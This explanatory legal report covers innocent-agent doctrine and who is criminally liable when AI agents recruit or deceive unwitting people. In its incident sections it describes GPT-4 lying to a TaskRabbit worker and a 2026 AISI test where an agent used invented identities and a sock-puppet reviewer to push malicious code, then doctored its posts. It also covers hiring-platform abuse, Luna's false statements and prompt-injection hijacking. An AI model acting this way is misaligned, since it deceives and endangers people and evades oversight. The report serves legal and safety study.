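# Innocent agents and criminal liability when AI agents get unwitting people to do harm

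## What an innocent agent is, and why AI agents raise the question

In criminal law, an innocent agent is a human being who carries out the conduct of a crime for someone else but lacks the guilty mind, or the age or sanity, that a conviction requires. *Participating in Crime* (2007), a report by the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a person who asks someone else to deliver a package. The carrier does not know that it contains a bomb, and the bomb kills the recipient, as the sender hoped. In law, the sender commits the murder, just as if the sender had delivered the bomb in person.

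Courts developed the innocent agent rule in cases about poisoners and adults who sent children to steal, and they assumed that whoever gave the instructions was human. An AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and can send messages, use websites or make payments, can now give such instructions too. Suppose it sends an unsuspecting person to fetch something that belongs to a stranger. That person has no guilty mind, and the software has none that a court would recognise. Whether anyone has committed a crime then depends on the people behind the software and on how far the rule extends to them.

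### Conduct, fault and the people involved

Most serious crimes have two parts. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is an act, together with any circumstances and results that the definition of the crime requires. The fault element (*mens rea*) is a state of mind, which may be intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence, depending on the crime. In the English law of theft, the conduct element is appropriating property that belongs to another, usually by taking it, and the fault element is dishonesty plus an intention to deprive the owner permanently. A guest who takes the wrong umbrella home by mistake has not committed theft, because the fault element is missing.

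The perpetrator is the person who in law commits the crime; many cases say "principal" instead. An accessory is guilty of the same crime because they helped or encouraged the perpetrator, or because they procured the crime, which means they intentionally brought about the perpetrator's conduct. Under section 8 of the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, an accessory faces the same trial and punishment as a perpetrator. The distinction still matters because an accessory's guilt is what the Law Commission calls "derivative", meaning that it depends on a crime by someone else. A person who hands an addict a prepared heroin syringe is not an accessory to the addict's death from injecting it, because the addict committed no offence by injecting.

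### The mother, the nurse and the child

Lawyers usually cite *R v Michael* (1840) for innocent agency. The details here come from Lexplug's student brief of the case, which is mistakenly titled *People v. Acosta*. Catherine Michael intended to kill her nine-month-old son, who was in the care of a nurse, Sarah Stephens. She gave Stephens about an ounce of laudanum, a preparation of opium, told her it was medicine and asked her to give the baby a teaspoonful every night. Stephens thought the baby needed no medicine and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Several days later, while Stephens was out, her own five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a large dose, which killed him.

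The jury convicted the mother of murder, and the trial judge asked the senior judges to decide, as a point of law, whether she had "administered" the poison when two other people had stood between her and the baby. They held that she had. Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, another brief of the case, explains that the boy was an involuntary agent and that it was as though the mother had given the poison herself.

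The case is a rather odd illustration of the doctrine. The nurse, whom the mother tried to use, only put a bottle down, and the fatal dose was given by a boy the mother had not asked to do anything. Alldridge (1990) argues in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* that the conviction needed no special doctrine. Murder is a crime of result, which requires that the accused caused a death, by whatever means. The mother did cause one, and a court can say so without treating the boy's act as hers.

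Theft is different, because the law of theft forbids an act. If the only person who takes the thing knows nothing of the crime, a court can convict the instigator as a thief only by counting that person's taking as the instigator's. Alldridge's example is Fagin in *Oliver Twist*, who sends boys under the age of criminal responsibility to steal handkerchiefs. On the received English view, Fagin himself steals each time a boy takes one. Alldridge thinks this distorts the language and also raises a problem of timing, since a court normally looks for the guilty mind at the moment of the act, and Fagin may be asleep when a boy takes the handkerchief. One answer is that Fagin's state of mind when he sent the boys out is what counts. Alldridge replies that courts judge accessories that way, and he would convict Fagin as one. His objection is strong as a matter of description, but it has not displaced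 the received view. When an errand ends in a taking, the doctrine allows a court to convict the instigator as a thief, which causation alone would not.

### Why the common law needed the doctrine

The difficulty arose with accessories, because the common law held that nobody could be an accessory unless there was a perpetrator whom a court could convict. Writers generally trace this dogma to remarks in *Vaux's Case* of 1591. Until the late eighteenth century, a stricter procedural rule also barred the Crown from indicting an accessory before the perpetrator had been convicted, and parts of that rule survived until 1826.

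Under those rules, Catherine Michael could not be convicted as an accessory, because the nurse had committed no crime and the five-year-old could not commit one. Alldridge points out that the judges in the formative cases could therefore only convict the defendant as the perpetrator or acquit her.

Courts had faced the same situation in earlier poisoning cases. In 1575 a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. In a 1665 case, a woman gave one of her daughters a powder for her estranged husband's cold, another daughter administered it, and it killed him. The court held the woman guilty as principal and the daughters blameless because neither knew the powder was poison.

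In the High Court of Australia's *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), Justices McHugh and Gummow gave much the same history. They called innocent agency a "rule of necessity", a phrase from a 1762 treatise, and said it solved a logical difficulty about secondary parties. Alldridge, more critically, calls it "a card to be pulled from the sleeve of the prosecutor". Both descriptions fit a rule that judges made to stop obviously guilty people escaping through a gap in the law of accessories. English courts later also dealt with the gap by convicting as an accessory someone who procured only the conduct element of a crime, but innocent agency is the older and more direct way to convict.

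### The rule in different legal systems

In English law, the doctrine still exists only in case law. The Law Commission summarised it in one sentence, conceded that its limits were uncertain, and drafted a statute to replace it, but Parliament has not enacted the draft. Other legal systems have codified the rule, and the table paraphrases the main texts.

| Text | Who counts as the perpetrator | Must the person who acts be innocent? |
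|---|---|---|
| English common law | Someone who intentionally causes an innocent agent to carry out the conduct element | Yes |
| Australian Criminal Code, section 11.3 | Someone who has the required fault element and procures conduct that would have been an offence had the procurer engaged in it | No proof of innocence needed |
| United States Code, title 18, section 2(b) | Someone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal offence if that person or another performed it directly | Not part of the wording |
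| Model Penal Code, section 2.06(2)(a) | Someone who, with the culpability that the offence requires, causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in the conduct | Yes, or "irresponsible" |
| German Criminal Code, section 25(1) | Someone who commits the offence "through another" | Usually; the wording leaves it open |
| Rome Statute, article 25(3)(a) | Someone who commits the crime through another person | No |

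The Australian provision covers federal offences. The Attorney-General's Department's guide for practitioners, *11.3 Innocent agency*, gives an example in which A induces an unwitting dupe to take B's goods from a storeroom and bring them to A. If A is dishonest and means to deprive B of the goods, the theft is complete when the dupe collects them, even though A has done nothing that looks like taking. If A instead posts a fraudulent order to B and sends the dupe to pick up the goods, A's deception and the dupe's obtaining of the goods can together make up one offence. The prosecution must prove that the defendant procured the conduct, but it need not prove that the dupe was innocent, despite the heading "Innocent agency".

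Section 2(b) is the general rule for United States federal crimes. Its wording is the broadest of the six because it refers to causing an act and does not require an innocent person. The words "or another" widen it further by covering a defendant who could not have committed the offence in person. The Australian test is narrower on that point because the conduct must be something that would have been an offence if the procurer had engaged in it. The Model Penal Code, an American Law Institute template that many states have drawn on, makes one person legally accountable for another's conduct, and its term "irresponsible" includes people such as young children and the insane.

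German lawyers call the idea *mittelbare Täterschaft*, or indirect perpetration. Koch's teaching article on the standard cases, *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB* (2008), begins with one that closely resembles *Michael*. A doctor hands a trusting nurse a syringe of deadly poison, says it holds a harmless painkiller and tells the nurse to inject a patient. The nurse has no intention to kill. The doctor commits the homicide through the nurse because the doctor controls events by knowing more, which German writers call control through error. They also recognise control through coercion and through command of an organisation.

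Alldridge cites Germany as a country where an accessory's guilt can rest on a wrongful act, even if no perpetrator can be convicted. That is partly true, but Koch explains that a German instigator is guilty only if someone else commits an intentional and unlawful act, though that person need not be to blame for it. A nurse whom the doctor has deceived about the syringe does not kill intentionally, so even this broader law of accessories needs a separate category for the doctor.

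The Rome Statute is the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Under article 25(3)(a), a person can commit a crime through another person, whether or not the other person is criminally responsible. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, lists this alongside committing a crime alone or jointly with others.

The last column of the table matters most when nobody can be sure what the person who acted knew. The common law doctrine of innocent agency requires that person to have been ignorant or to have lacked capacity; Justices McHugh and Gummow said it "necessarily depends" on innocence. But an Australian federal prosecutor can secure a conviction against the person behind the act without establishing what the person who acted knew.

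### Three meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" caused confusion in this area of law long before software agents existed. In October 1999, Anthony Pinkstone handed staff of the airline Ansett at Sydney airport two boxes to carry to Perth, one of which contained 725 grams of methylamphetamine. When his case reached the High Court, both sides accepted that Ansett was his "innocent agent" and that its carriage of the box counted as his own conduct. Justices McHugh and Gummow still objected to the term, which they thought only caused confusion in this context, and preferred "innocent instrument".

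Their reason was that the word already has a meaning in private law. There, an agent is a person with authority to create legal relations between someone else, the principal, and third parties, as when a purchasing manager signs a contract for a company. An innocent agent needs no such authority. Ansett had a contract with Pinkstone, but the contract was not the reason its conduct counted as his, and the five-year-old in *Michael* had no dealings with the mother at all. "Principal" is also ambiguous, since it means the person the agent represents in private law but the perpetrator in criminal law.

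An AI agent differs from both because it is not a person. A single errand can involve all three kinds of agent. For example, a purchasing manager, who is the company's agent in private law, uses an AI agent, which hires a driver to collect some goods. The driver, who doesn't know that the goods belong to someone else, is an innocent agent.

A chatbot that only answers questions leaves any action to its reader. An AI agent with a goal, an account and a means of payment can search websites, compare offers, write to strangers, book and pay for a delivery, and change its plan when a reply is unhelpful. The user, the person or organisation that gives the agent its goal, may never see the individual messages. The agent generally cannot handle physical objects itself, so it needs someone on the spot to take an object out of a building. That person, here called the recruited person, may know only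 what the agent's message contains.

### Software as the instrument, and a human as the instrument

Lawyers have connected innocent agency with AI for some time, usually with the machine as the innocent agent. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed a "Perpetration-via-Another" model in which a human programmer or user has the guilty mind, the AI system carries out the conduct, and the law treats the system like a small child or any other innocent agent.

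The comparison is workable, but a court may not need it. Coco reports that most scholars of international law regard AI as a tool and want responsibility to stay with the human behind it. Someone who commits a crime with a tool, such as a burglar with a drill, is an ordinary perpetrator. The Australian, Model Penal Code and Rome Statute texts all refer to another *person*, and software is not a person.

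When an AI agent deceives a courier, the roles are reversed, with the human as the instrument and the AI agent in the place of Catherine Michael or the doctor with the syringe. The AI agent makes the false statement and has information that the courier lacks. Koch's account of control through error requires someone behind the scenes who knows more than the person who acts and deliberately exploits the difference. Here, the only record that the goods belong to a stranger may be in the AI agent's files. Yet every text in the table requires a *person* with a guilty mind in that place. Coco notes that all existing forms of criminal participation require some mental element, and that AI as people usually conceive of it has none. Some scholars would change the law to let courts punish AI systems themselves, but the dominant position in international law is against it.

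A court therefore has to look beyond the AI agent for a human to hold liable. If the user wanted the crime, the AI agent is the user's instrument, and the recruited person is another instrument further down the chain. In a roughly similar scenario from Coco, a cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. The enemy's forces deploy the system without knowing this, and it strikes civilian areas. The specialist has a guilty mind, even though both software and unwitting people stand between the specialist and the deaths.

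The case is harder when no person with a guilty mind starts the chain of events. Coco separates violations that people commit *with* AI, which remain attributable to humans, from violations *by* AI, where the system has acted autonomously and unpredictably and it is doubtful whether anyone is liable. This can create a responsibility gap, in which no court can convict anyone for a harm that would be a crime if one human had done it knowingly.

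### The camera

A hypothetical errand shows how these questions could come before a court. It resembles the Australian storeroom scenario and a Law Commission example in which one person gets another to "collect" an item from a house by lying that the owner has agreed.

A user gives an AI agent a task that involves a camera. The AI agent pays a courier £40 to fetch a camera worth £3,000 from a shared studio, and tells the courier that the camera belongs to the client. In fact, it belongs to someone else. Unless a variant changes the facts, the courier believes the message, collects the camera and delivers it.

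- Variant A: the user ordered the theft.
- Variant B: the user asked only for a camera by tonight, and the AI agent arrived at the rest on its own.
- Variant C: the courier has reason to suspect that the camera is not the client's.
- Variant D: the receptionist at the studio refuses to hand the camera over.

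## How AI agents have tried to get people to act for them

In the camera example, the AI agent writes to a stranger, pays for an errand and gives a false reason for it. AI agents have already done each of these things with real people, although no well-documented case has ended with an unwitting person carrying out the conduct of a crime. In some cases a human told the AI agent to recruit someone, while in others the human only set a goal and the AI agent came up with the plan to recruit or deceive someone. This is roughly the difference between variants A and B of the camera example, but published accounts often don't distinguish the two clearly.

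### The worker who solved a CAPTCHA

The best-known episode comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. According to a short account that OpenAI published and Vice reported, the model sought help from a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle, often made of images, that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked whether it was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

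The testers' transcript, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, shows much more human involvement. The testers told the model to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it, and a researcher operated the browser on the model's instructions. The model offered $20, and the worker opened the account within minutes. When another CAPTCHA blocked the login, the model proposed giving the CAPTCHA to a second copy of itself. The researcher deleted that proposal and added a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

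Humans had told the model to recruit the worker and had given it a false name, but it decided on its own to lie to keep the worker helping. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. The worker accepted the excuse and sent an answer, but the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time the model submitted it.

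### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent went further and tried to deceive people whom nobody had told it to contact. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing two simulated computer networks. On each, an AI agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One AI agent took most of the actions in one long sequence.

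In that sequence, the AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The project's maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept, so the AI agent needed their approval. It researched them, wrote to them under invented identities and opened a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted parts of the institute's technical report on his blog, reproduced a summary of the model's reasoning. The model planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own so that the two would not look coordinated. The AI agent seems to have chosen the wrong project, mistakenly believing that it was connected with the challenge.

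A maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the AI agent briefly gained access to that environment. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but added that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

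The maintainer's position resembles that of the receptionist in variant D. The maintainer refused to approve the code, but if they had believed the invented reviewers and approved it, they would have unwittingly completed an act that the AI agent could not complete alone.

Nobody had instructed the AI agent to deceive people or forbidden it to manipulate them. AISI says it had not previously seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Staff had deliberately given the agent internet access from the start, so it did not break out of its test environment. They had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, a configuration that the public cannot buy. In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt led the model to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within its intended scope. This only partly explains the behaviour,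 which also occurred in some runs where the prompt contained everything necessary.

The institute could not say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. It also could not establish when the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought they were part of a fictional exercise. The institute planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, but the scope of the review was still under discussion when the institute published.

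An OpenAI spokesperson also told Axios that the tests had reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary use, according to *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The article reported that the parties had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how tests with internet access would run. Willison was not at all surprised that models attacked real targets under those settings, but the institute said it had not anticipated the extent or severity of the attacks.

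A more important limit for this report is the kind of task. The staff had asked for a break-in, though only into a simulated network. The behavior of an AI agent that carries a hacking exercise over to real targets is weak evidence of what one would do if a user asked for a camera by tonight. The incident does establish that an AI agent can decide to deceive a particular person to reach its goal, invent other people to make the deception convincing, and keep this up for more than a day, all without a human suggesting any of it.

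### A marketplace for hiring people

Since February 2026, AI agents have also been able to reach people who, unlike the maintainers, have offered to work for others. RentAHuman, a website that the software engineer Alex Liteplo launched with Patricia Tani, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Becher (2026) explains in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that once a developer connects an AI agent to the site, the agent can search workers' profiles by location and hourly rate and message one of them, or post a task and choose among the applicants. The site holds the payment until the AI agent accepts the worker's proof, typically a photograph with a time or location stamp.

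Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, published the first measurement of this market in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). On 20 February 2026 they downloaded the 303 task postings then public, all from the site's first weeks. Each record showed how the poster had connected. Of the postings, 204 came through the ordinary web page and 99 came through channels that let software submit postings directly. Of those 99, 52 used an API key, a code that identifies a program to the site, and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

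A programmatic posting isn't necessarily autonomous, because someone can write a short script that submits a list of tasks or tell a connected AI model exactly what to post. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this, and looked for signs of automation. The median gap between consecutive programmatic postings was four minutes, compared with about 34 minutes on the web page. The busiest account on the Model Context Protocol submitted 20 postings with a median gap of 28 seconds, under three display names, one of which was "Claude". Some postings asked workers to send results to an address that only a program running on the poster's own computer could use.

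This is good evidence that software sent the postings and collected the answers, but much weaker evidence that software thought of them, since a person with a script would leave the same traces. The researchers call 99 a lower bound because a bot can also operate the web page and pass for a human visitor. They are right about automated posting, but the number of tasks that an AI agent devised on its own is unknown and could be far smaller. Becher also reports that Reece Rogers, a *Wired* reporter, looked for work on the site and found human founders micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their AI startups.

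Workers saw the immediate instructions but had no reliable way to find out whether a person or a program had issued them, or what they were for. Each record has a field for the type of poster, which read "human" for 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 programmatic ones.

### What the postings asked people to do

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 postings separately, marked the ones relevant to security and sorted those into six classes of abuse. They agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on relevance and 0.81 on class, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

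| Class of abuse | Postings | Example | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | Open email and phone accounts for someone else, with up to 100 workers | $13 |
| Identity proxy | 4 | Pose as another person in job interviews and daily team meetings | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Telephone a public library and report its opening hours | $10 |
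| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account, with up to 500 workers | $1 |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | Give unspecified "assistance" with login codes | $60 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | Register with a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link | $4 |

The classes vary widely in seriousness. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance postings were about the library's opening hours. Both researchers also marked as security-relevant a request from an account named "Clawdia" for someone to meet a man at the door of a Barcelona venue at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. The worry is that the same mechanism could be used to find out when a building is empty or where a person will be, and one posting was a request for workers to locate a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person. But phoning a library is not a crime, and counting it as abuse makes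 the total seem more serious than it is.

The postings for bulk accounts and for impersonation come much closer to fraud. Mehta and Deshkumar cite both as evidence of malicious humans on the site, where the software provides automation and "the human provides intent". They describe AI agents that exceed their users' wishes as only "partially observed". Their examples of this, which look less criminal, are Clawdia's soft drink and a coding assistant that posted seven software and design jobs, perhaps without its user's knowledge.

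The study also gives two different totals for abusive postings. The six classes add up to 35, or 12 per cent of the sample, but the results for the screening rules include 51, or 17 per cent. Every abusive posting was supposed to have a class, so at least 16 were left out. Neither share is unusually high for online piecework, since earlier studies cited in the paper found abuse in about 30 per cent of jobs on the freelance site Freelancer.com. The abstract gives $25 as the median price of abuse, but that figure covers all the postings, abusive or not, except two jokes, and four of the six classes of abuse paid less.

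Very few of the jobs led to a recorded hire. The 303 postings offered 12,049 places in total, as one posting can seek hundreds of workers. The researchers count 295 filled places in one passage (2.4 per cent) but give a fill rate of 0.8 per cent in another. The median posting drew 29 applications, so a lack of willing workers was not the reason for the few hires.

Low hiring figures may understate how much people did. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but was never accepted or paid. The poster got what it wanted, though the site never recorded the applicant as hired. Of the 37 postings marked "completed", 35 likewise showed no filled places. Some of these may also have got work from applicants without hiring them, while others may have been abandoned.

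### Would simple screening have caught them?

Mehta and Deshkumar found hardly any moderation on the site, so they tested seven simple rules on the postings they had collected. Four of the rules look for wording about opening accounts, sharing login details, getting around login codes, or confidentiality and impersonation. The other three look for contact or payment outside the platform, many places at low pay, and mass following on social media. Together, the rules flagged 52 postings, and the researchers counted 51 of them as abusive.

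That result probably overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the postings and then tested them on the same postings. They also re-examined two borderline postings that the rules had flagged and counted both as abusive. They concede that a careful poster could reword a request or split a large job into smaller ones to evade the rules.

The rules would not flag the camera errand, which needs one courier, pays an ordinary fee and involves no accounts, passcodes or secrecy. Such screening can catch bulk fraud when the wording or the numbers are suspicious. A theft through a deceived courier looks like an ordinary delivery, because the only thing wrong with the request is a false statement about who owns the goods.

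Later evidence about the marketplace is thin. According to Becher, Tani said in March 2026 that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Becher also reported complaints about scams and payment errors. RentAHuman has since advertised more than 787,000 profiles, compared with 539,000 registered workers in February. It now seeks human customers too, suggests sending someone to "collect a package", and still offers to let an AI agent choose the worker. The number of profiles shows how many people have signed up, but is little guide to how often AI agents hire them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, cautions that researchers would need to repeat the measurements on other platforms and over time to generalise about how common abuse is.

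### Shop staff with an AI manager

The clearest record of AI agents hiring people involves lawful work. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents perform in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company then asked an AI agent called Luna to set up a profitable store there. Luna could go online and had a company payment card and a budget of $100,000.

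Andon Labs' founders told Good Morning America that the prompt they gave their AI agent, Luna, was fairly simple. Luna started with the shop's brand and stock, while the company's own team did the first physical jobs. Luna then concluded that the shop needed somebody there every day, advertised on the job site Indeed and hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and legal protection. It also reports that another of the company's AI agents recruited a barista for a café by advertising the job, screening applicants, interviewing them by telephone and making offers. When Luna later recommended dismissing a worker, humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

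OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, reports that Luna made false statements about the store and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI system wrote the summary, so it deserves less weight than the news reports.

Luna's case is relevant to variant B because the founders asked for a profitable shop and the AI agent worked out for itself that this required people. In the incident at the UK institute, an AI agent turned to deception without instructions, which is the other element of variant B. No documented case combines the two in an ordinary commercial errand. Andon Labs also openly took responsibility for its AI agent as the legal employer, whereas a courier who takes a one-off job from an unknown account may have no one responsible to ask.

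### Dangers that remain hypothetical

Much of the legal writing concerns schemes nobody has yet documented. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up to RentAHuman out of curiosity, gives a hypothetical example in which a user tells an AI agent to find out everything about someone's daily routine. The AI agent divides the job among strangers. One notes when the person leaves a building in the morning, another photographs an address the person visits in the afternoon, and a third records which car is parked outside a house at night. Each errand looks harmless, and only the AI agent and the user can see all of them together.

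Mehta and Deshkumar sketch a similar scheme, in which workers telephone organisations with a misleading script, believing they are gathering routine information. They also consider an attacker who takes over somebody else's AI agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads, and then uses it to hire people. They found no example of this and call it theoretical. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) likewise uses invented scenarios and calls the hiring of humans by AI agents under-researched.

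The surveillance scheme is the most plausible of these because it requires only a user with a bad purpose and the services RentAHuman already offers. It would also be the hardest to detect, since the workers would have no reason to complain and the person being watched might never notice them.

### No decided case

No court appears to have decided a case in which an AI agent recruited or deceived the person who carried out the criminal act. The reports on GPT-4, the AISI tests, RentAHuman and Luna mention no prosecution, which is unsurprising where the deceptions failed or the work was lawful. Some of the RentAHuman postings might have justified an investigation, but no investigation has become public.

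Courts are hearing other cases involving AI and crime. *Welcome to the Age of AI Crime and Punishment* (Fitzgerald, 2026) summarises a *Bloomberg Businessweek* feature by Evan Ratliff about chatbots that helped people commit crimes, lawyers who tried to keep clients' chats with AI out of evidence, and AI agents that did things which would be illegal for a human. Ratliff treats liability for the agents' actions as an open question, and JURIST's commentator says the law has yet to settle who is responsible for a criminal task. A prosecutor with a case like the camera would therefore have to argue from decisions about human instigators, such as *Michael* and *Pinkstone*.

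## Deciding whether the recruited person is innocent

Once the camera's owner reports it missing, the police will probably find the courier first. The receptionist can describe the courier, and the delivery platform has a name and bank details on file, while the user may be abroad or anonymous. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns that when investigators cannot identify the user, they may have a strong incentive to hold the recruited person responsible because they can find no one else.

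Whether the courier is innocent depends on the offence. A prosecutor chooses a charge, checks which fault element it requires, and compares that with what the courier knew, suspected or avoided finding out at the time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* bases the recruited person's liability on knowledge in every scenario, and in some also on wilful ignorance. This test is about right for murder or theft but too simple for several other offences a courier might commit.

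### The same ignorance under different charges

| Fault element | English example | Recruited person who suspected nothing | Recruited person who suspected but did not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty and intention | Theft | Not guilty | Suspicion alone is usually too little |
| Knowledge or belief | Handling stolen goods | Not guilty | Guilty only if the jury infers knowledge or belief |
| Suspicion | Money laundering | Not guilty | Guilty, if the property really came from crime |
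| Reasonable cause to suspect | Funding terrorism | Guilty if a reasonable person with the same information would have suspected | Guilty on the same condition |
| Gross negligence | Manslaughter | Guilty if they owed the victim a duty of care and a gross breach of it caused the death | The same, with the suspicion as evidence against them |
| None (strict liability) | Possessing a prohibited firearm | Guilty | Guilty |

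In cases of handling stolen goods, English courts consider the defendant's own state of mind. A defendant is not guilty merely because the circumstances would have led a reasonable person to ask questions.

Suspicion is enough for money laundering under section 328 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. A person commits an offence by joining an arrangement that they know or suspect helps someone else to acquire, keep, use or control criminal property. The usual definition of suspicion comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Regina v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva* (2006), which requires the defendant to think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that the relevant facts exist. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not be clear or based on reasonable grounds.

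Money mules, who let criminals move funds through their accounts, face this test, and they often say afterwards that the payments seemed legitimate. *Jacob Gross v R* (2024), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a more sophisticated version. Gross, who ran a car-parts business in north London, opened merchant accounts, which let a business take card payments, and told the providers they were for car repairs and jewellery. Other people used the accounts to collect £1,623,728 from illegal online sales of medicines. Gross said that a respected man in his community had assured him the product was a lawful herbal supplement, and that he had not known or suspected anything criminal.

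The jury asked whether it had to be sure that Gross knew or suspected that illegal medicines were involved, or only that he thought the money was criminal. The judge said the second was enough. Gross had admitted sending a provider fake invoices and spreading payments over several accounts to avoid triggering anti-laundering checks, which did not help his story. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to 21 months' imprisonment, suspended for two years. On appeal, his barrister accepted that the judge's answer was correct in law but argued that the change of emphasis had been unfair.

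If an AI agent asks someone to receive £5,000 and forward £4,700, that person can be guilty without knowing what the scheme is. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a worker who accepts a huge transfer without checking it would be negligent. That could matter in a civil claim, but a careless person who suspected nothing has not committed the section 328 offence.

Under the law on terrorist funding, a person can be guilty without suspecting anything. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Sally Lane and John Letts* (2018) concerned two people charged with sending money overseas when they knew, or had "reasonable cause to suspect", that it might be used for terrorism. The defendants argued that the offence required actual suspicion. The court disagreed, partly because Parliament had deliberately replaced "knowing or suspecting" with the present wording in 1989. The test was whether a reasonable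 person with the defendants' information would have suspected it, not merely whether such a person might have. Lord Hughes said this was not strict liability, because the court must still consider what the defendants had seen and been told.

That ruling came before the trial. In 2019 a jury convicted both defendants on one count, for sending £223 meant for their son in Syria, and the judge suspended their 15-month sentences.

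Similar words can have a different effect in another statute. In *Saik* (2006), the House of Lords held that "reasonable grounds to suspect", in an older money-laundering offence, also required actual suspicion. The UK Supreme Court later explained that the offence required a purpose of helping someone to avoid prosecution or confiscation, which nobody can have without suspecting that the money came from crime.

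### Guilty without knowing

Courts presume that Parliament does not intend to make criminals of blameless people, so they normally read a fault element into a statute that does not mention one. Firearms are an important exception. The Court of Appeal's *R v Gregory* (2011) confirmed that possessing a firearm without a certificate is a strict liability offence. A defendant who believes that they are carrying an innocent object has no defence to possessing prohibited ammunition, according to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's case note *R v Nasir Zahid* (2010).

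The Court of Appeal case *R v Boateng* (2011) shows how this works when a criminal uses another person. A friend left a bag at the flat of Mary Boateng, a student with no criminal record, and she was told not to touch it. She suspected it contained "something bad". Two days later the police found a small pistol and 305 rounds of ammunition inside. Boateng pleaded guilty, and after hearing her evidence the judge accepted she had not known what was in the bag. He still imposed the five-year statutory minimum, saying he would have passed a shorter sentence if he could.

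There was no doubt that she was guilty, but the Court of Appeal reduced her sentence to two years because her ignorance was an exceptional circumstance. The judges were also concerned that leniency might encourage criminals to leave guns with people they could trust not to look inside the bag. An AI agent could easily find such people by messaging fifty couriers and dropping anyone who asked about the contents.

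Some offences fall between these extremes. In *Regina v Johnson* (2017), a man who had smuggled drugs and mobile phone SIM cards into a prison said he had acted in ignorance. The court held that, to be guilty, he needed to know only that he was carrying something prohibited. If an AI agent convinced a courier that a parcel contained a birthday card, the courier would have a defence to that charge, but not to a charge of possessing a pistol hidden in the parcel.

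### Wilful blindness

Where an offence does require knowledge, a recruited person might try to stay innocent by deliberately not learning the relevant facts. The doctrine of wilful blindness is meant to prevent this. The leading American test comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a US Supreme Court patent case. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

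The court took its test from criminal law. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. This is stricter than recklessness, which requires only awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk, and much stricter than negligence, where the defendant should have noticed the risk but did not. The court rejected the lower court's weaker standard of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, but still found enough evidence against the manufacturer.

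English judges tend to treat a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts as evidence that he knew them. In *Regina v Griffiths* (1974), the Court of Appeal approved a direction that a jury may find that a defendant knew or believed goods to be stolen because he had deliberately closed his eyes to the circumstances. *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, a review of Alexander Sarch's book on the subject, gives *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986) as the leading English authority. Solicitors Journal's *Wilful blindness* quotes a more recent description of such avoidance as "a conscious decision not to enquire for fear of discovering an inconvenient truth".

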